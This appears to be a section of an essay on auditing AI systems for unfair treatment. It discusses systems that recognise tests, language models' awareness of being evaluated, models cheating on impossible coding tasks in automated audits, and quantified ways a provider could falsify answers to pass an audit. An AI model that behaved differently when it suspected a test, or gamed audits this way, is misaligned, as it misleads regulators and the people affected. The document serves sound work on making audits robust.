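The formula assumes that the system recognises both personas equally often. If it doesn't, recognition can create a difference as well as hide one. Suppose a fair assistant mentions 2.2 risks to every ordinary customer and all five to anyone it takes for a tester. If it recognises 10% of the synthetic 33-year-olds and 40% of the synthetic 60-year-olds, it will mention an average of 2.48 risks to the younger group and 3.32 to the older one. The audit would show a gap of 0.84 risks that doesn't exist among real customers.

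### Evidence from TikTok and Meta

When an audit finds less than expected, it can be very hard to establish why. In July 2021, the *Wall Street Journal* reported on a TikTok account that watched videos about subjects such as depression and sadness twice, and other videos once. After 224 videos, 93% of those it received were about depression. A few months later, Aarne (2022), in *Auditing TikTok's Recommender System with Sock Puppets*, a master's thesis at the University of Helsinki, found little or no personalisation. Accounts that showed interest in politics, frisbee golf, school, cooking or cleaning did not receive clearly more videos on those subjects than other accounts. When Aarne tried to repeat the newspaper's experiment, the account saw two videos about depression in almost six hours of watching, the first after about 700 videos.

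Aarne thinks TikTok probably changed its recommender in response to the newspaper. In December 2021, TikTok announced that it was testing ways to avoid showing users series of similar videos on subjects such as sadness. The explanation is plausible but still a conjecture. The attempted replication ended in November, before the announcement, and consisted of one session without a logged-in account.

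The thesis also lists other possible explanations. The accounts watched for hours at a time, used TikTok's website instead of its app, and mostly ran in Finland, where TikTok had fewer local videos to choose from. They resembled one another technically, so TikTok may have treated them as one user. Aarne doubts that this could have invalidated the results and does not claim that TikTok recognised a test.

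An audit that finds no effect of age is more convincing if the same accounts show a clear effect of something else. Yan and Wu, for example, checked that TikTok had learned each account's politics. If an account's feed doesn't respond even to its interests, as in Helsinki, the auditor can't conclude much from finding no response to age. Looking for a second effect should expose a crude bot filter that gives every suspected account the same feed, but it would miss a system that removed only the differences linked to the attribute under audit.

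Meta's handling of searches by Japanese regulators is better documented, though it didn't involve synthetic users. Reuters' *Meta created ‘playbook’ to fend off pressure to crack down on scammers* (2026), also carried by Carrier Management (2025), draws on internal company documents. Regulators were using Meta's Ad Library, a public database of ads on Facebook and Instagram, to judge how well the company dealt with scams. Meta's staff identified the keywords and celebrity names that people in Japan most often used to find fraudulent ads, then repeatedly ran the same searches and deleted suspicious ads. According to the documents, the aim was to make problematic content "not findable" for regulators, investigators and journalists. The searches had found no such ads for four days, according to one memo.

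Meta told Reuters this was not misleading, because it removed the ads from its platforms as well as from the library. It also said that user reports of scams had fallen by 50% in the past year. The deletions benefited anyone who would otherwise have seen those ads, but they also made the regulators' searches a poor guide to the rest of the platform. If a platform carries 10,000 scam ads and the usual searches find 500, deleting those 500 reduces the number found to zero but the true number by only 5%. A regulator could have avoided much of this problem by using new search terms each time or by drawing a random sample from all the ads.

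### How often language models suspect a test

Models can often distinguish tests from ordinary use when asked to. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) gave models transcripts from both tests and real use and asked them to tell which were which. Gemini 2.5 Pro, since superseded, scored 0.83 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.92 for people. That score doesn't measure how often a model considers whether it is being tested when nobody raises the subject.

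In the study of user identities by Zhong and colleagues, Claude mentioned a possible test in 1.5% of responses in the main experiment and in up to 48% for some users whose job was testing AI systems. These rates count only suspicions in the written reasoning, so the true rates could be higher.

Automated auditors add a further complication because they invent the whole scenario. Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026), in *Audit tools of the trade*, studied Petri, a tool in which one language model invents a scenario to test another. A panel of three other models then scored the transcripts from 1 to 10 for several qualities, including signs of evaluation awareness. Most awareness scores were at the bottom of the scale, which suggests that the tested models, Grok 4.5 and DeepSeek V4 Flash, seldom gave clear signs of suspicion. However, the study doesn't give a rate that an auditor could use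 as r.

The main experiments show how much an automated audit depends on its set-up. The researchers gave some auditor models a real codebase for inspiration, a method that earlier work had found to make scenarios more realistic. With Grok 4.5 as the auditor, average scores for cheating on impossible coding tasks fell from 4.8 to 1.3 for one tested model and from 3.9 to 1.8 for the other when the auditor had the codebase. The panel also rated these scenarios as more realistic. If models behaved well mainly because they suspected a test, more realistic scenarios should have led to more cheating. However, the codebase may have left the auditor less freedom to create a tempting situation, so this is weak evidence against an effect of test awareness.

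A paired audit should therefore give the auditor model the same instructions and resources for both personas. Slater and colleagues also found that describing a related benchmark to the auditor model raised the scores for cheating. If an automated auditor received different background material for the 33-year-old and the 60-year-old, that material could easily create a difference between their results.

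None of these studies tested whether a model treats different users more equally when it suspects an evaluation. Zhong and colleagues come closest, because Claude's stated confidence fell with the same profiles that made it mention evaluations more often. But those profiles also changed the user's job, so the results can't separate the effect of the job from that of suspicion.

An auditor could test this by telling the assistant, in a random half of the pairs, that the conversation is an evaluation. If the gap between the 33-year-old and the 60-year-old is smaller in that half, being told about the evaluation affects how equally the assistant treats them. If the two gaps are similar, the main result is easier to trust. But a model may respond differently when it is told about a test than when it infers one, and comparing two gaps takes a much larger sample than measuring one.

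### Comparing audits with ordinary use

The engineers who measured Volkswagen's emissions on the road compared official tests with normal driving. An auditor can similarly compare test results with data from real users, obtained through donations or legal access. If an assistant's answers differ by age for real customers but not for synthetic ones, it may have detected the test, but the real customers may also have asked different questions.

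Replaying real requests removes much of that uncertainty. Suppose 200 customers donate the questions they asked and the answers they received. The auditor sends each question again from a test account with the same customer profile and earlier messages, then counts the risks mentioned in both answers. If the original answers average about 2.8 risks and the replayed answers about 4.5, the assistant probably treats tests differently. The auditor should replay the questions soon after the original conversations, because an update to the assistant could cause the same discrepancy. The auditor should also compare the results separately for each age group, since the assistant might change its answers for only one group.

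Unannounced audits at varied times protect against a company that improves its system only for an inspection. Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues (2025) point out in *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* that regulatory practice currently requires auditors to give platforms advance notice. If the bank's assistant treated customers equally on a random half of days, the chance that ten randomly chosen days would all look fair would be about 1 in 1,000. But varied timing doesn't help if the system recognises audit requests as they arrive.

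Even when researchers work with the company, the algorithm can change without notice during a study, as happened in research on political polarisation on Facebook in 2020. A record of when the system changed would help an auditor decide whether a result applies to normal conditions.

Several independent auditors who use their own questions and accounts are less likely to share a feature that the system recognises. If one finds a 10-point gap and another finds none, both have a reason to investigate. Agreement is weaker evidence when the auditors use the same software or public test questions, because the system could recognise all of them for the same reason. It also helps if the company doesn't choose or pay the auditors, though financial independence doesn't stop the system from recognising them automatically.

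Inspecting a system's logs can settle questions that no outside test can. A regulator with the necessary legal powers could require the bank to hand over the answers it gave real customers, along with any labels marking accounts as suspected bots or testers. The regulator could then look up the auditor's accounts and calculate the share that had been labelled. If the system had labelled 60% of them and treated the personas in that group equally, a measured gap of 4 points between personas would imply a true gap of about 10.

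The main weakness of log inspections is that the company usually supplies the records. Researchers have found inconsistencies in data that Meta provided through Social Science One, a data-sharing programme. Checking a sample of the logs against conversations donated directly by customers would help reveal missing or altered entries. A language model's logs may not explicitly label suspected tests, so the regulator may still have to infer from differences in the answers whether the model recognised a test.

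### Guarantees against changes after an audit

Computer scientists have tried to design audits whose conclusions hold even if the company wants to cheat. In *Active Fairness Auditing*, Yan and Zhang (2022) call an audit manipulation-proof if its estimate stays accurate for every model the company could switch to afterwards without contradicting the answers it gave during the audit. They measure demographic parity, the gap between two groups in the share of people who receive a given decision.

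An ordinary random sample doesn't give this guarantee. Suppose a bank has 1,000 older customers and the auditor checks 500 of them, of whom 300 hear about the late-payment fee. The auditor estimates that 60% of all older customers hear about it. After the audit, the bank could keep its answers to those 500 the same but stop mentioning the fee to the other 500, which would lower the true rate to 30%, or mention it to all of the other 500, which would raise the rate to 80%.

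An auditor who knows what kind of model the company uses can rule out most of these changes. Suppose the auditor knows that the assistant mentions the fee to everyone above a certain age, and that the cut-off is one of 64 possible ages. Each question can halve the number of possible ages, so six well-chosen questions are enough to find the cut-off. Any later rule of the same kind that gave the same six answers must use the same cut-off, so the result would apply to every customer.

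This guarantee depends on three assumptions:

- The auditor knows which family of models the company uses.
- The answers during the audit come from the company's real model.
- The company never changes an answer it has already given, because the auditor could repeat the question.

The second assumption excludes cases like Volkswagen's, where the software behaved differently during tests. Manipulation-proof auditing in this original sense therefore protects against changes made after the audit, but not against special treatment during it.

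The first assumption helps little with large models. Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024) prove in *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* that if a model can fit any set of answers, no way of choosing questions gives a better guarantee than random sampling. The answer to one question then doesn't limit the answers to the others. Their proof concerns yes-or-no decisions, but a large language model is flexible enough that an auditor shouldn't expect a few well-chosen questions to reveal how it treats everyone.

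Verma, Manisha and Gujar (2026), in *Fairness Auditing*, calculate how much unfairness such a company could add after an audit. In the worst case, the gap between the groups can grow by at least

(N − B) / s

where N is the number of people whose answers the company could change to widen the gap, B is the number of people the auditor checks, and s is the size of the larger group. Suppose there are 1,000 younger and 1,000 older customers, and half of each group hears about the fee. The company could widen the gap by telling the other 500 older customers and no longer telling 500 younger ones, so N is 1,000. Even if the auditor chooses the best 400 people to check, the company can still create a gap of 600/1,000, or 60 percentage points.

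Checking more people reduces the possible gap, but the auditor would have to check 950 well-chosen customers to limit it to 5 points. Real companies probably can't cheat this efficiently. In the experiments by Verma and colleagues, ordinary models allowed less manipulation than the formula predicts, because they couldn't produce every possible pattern of answers. The simplest protection is to come back and ask new questions, since a company can preserve its old answers only for questions the auditor has already asked.

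### Guarantees against false answers during an audit

Garcia Bourrée and colleagues study platforms that give auditors different answers from the ones they give users. Their auditor has a set of cases with known correct answers and becomes suspicious if the platform gets too many of them wrong. The cases must be secret, because a platform that knows how the auditor will judge its answers can always choose answers that look both fair and accurate.

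How much secret cases help depends on the task. The researchers simulated audits of models that predicted employment from US census data or labelled photographs of celebrities. Ignoring the risk of detection, a platform could hide gaps of 10 to 20 percentage points. When the task was to recognise a smile, the gap it could hide without raising suspicion shrank towards zero as the number of cases rose from 100 to 5,000. In the other three experiments, it could still hide some of the gap. Honest models rarely disagree about whether someone is smiling, so false answers stand out. They disagree more about harder questions, so a dishonest platform can give more false answers without raising suspicion.

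The loan assistant presents a similar difficulty. The auditor can check whether each of the ten statements is true, but there is no single correct set of statements to include in an answer. An honest assistant may mention the late-payment fee on Monday and omit it on Tuesday. Answers collected from real customers can show how often it mentions the fee, but one unusual answer isn't evidence of cheating.

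A company that knows the exact audit questions may need to falsify very few answers to hide unfairness. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with 400 yes-or-no questions, divided equally between two groups. Each changed answer moves one group's rate by half a percentage point, so changing two answers hides one percentage point of unfairness. If the auditor has secretly included five questions with known answers, and the company has an 80% chance of failing to recognise each one, the auditor has only about a 2% chance of catching the deception.

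The proposed solution is to hide the 400 audit questions in a larger set of, for example, 2,000. The company must answer all 2,000 and commit to its answers. The auditor then uses private information retrieval, a cryptographic method, to read only the 400 answers they need. The company never learns which answers were read, so it can't concentrate its false answers on the audit questions.

In this example, according to a formula in the paper, changing 220 answers would give the company at least a 95% chance of passing. The chance of catching it with the same five known answers would then be about 37%. Godinot and colleagues describe 220 as the number of answers the company is forced to change, but their proof shows only that 220 changes would be enough. If about half of each group receives a "yes", an approximate calculation suggests that 84 changes would also give a 95% chance of passing,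 and the chance of detection would be about 16%. That is still a large improvement on 2%, but much less than 37%.

The method also needs the company's cooperation, so it suits a regulator more than an outside researcher. It hides which questions matter but not that an audit is taking place. The company could therefore answer all 2,000 questions with a fairer model than the one its customers use, and the auditor could detect the substitution only from the known answers. The auditor has to collect some of those answers through the same service as ordinary customers, without the system recognising the requests as a test.
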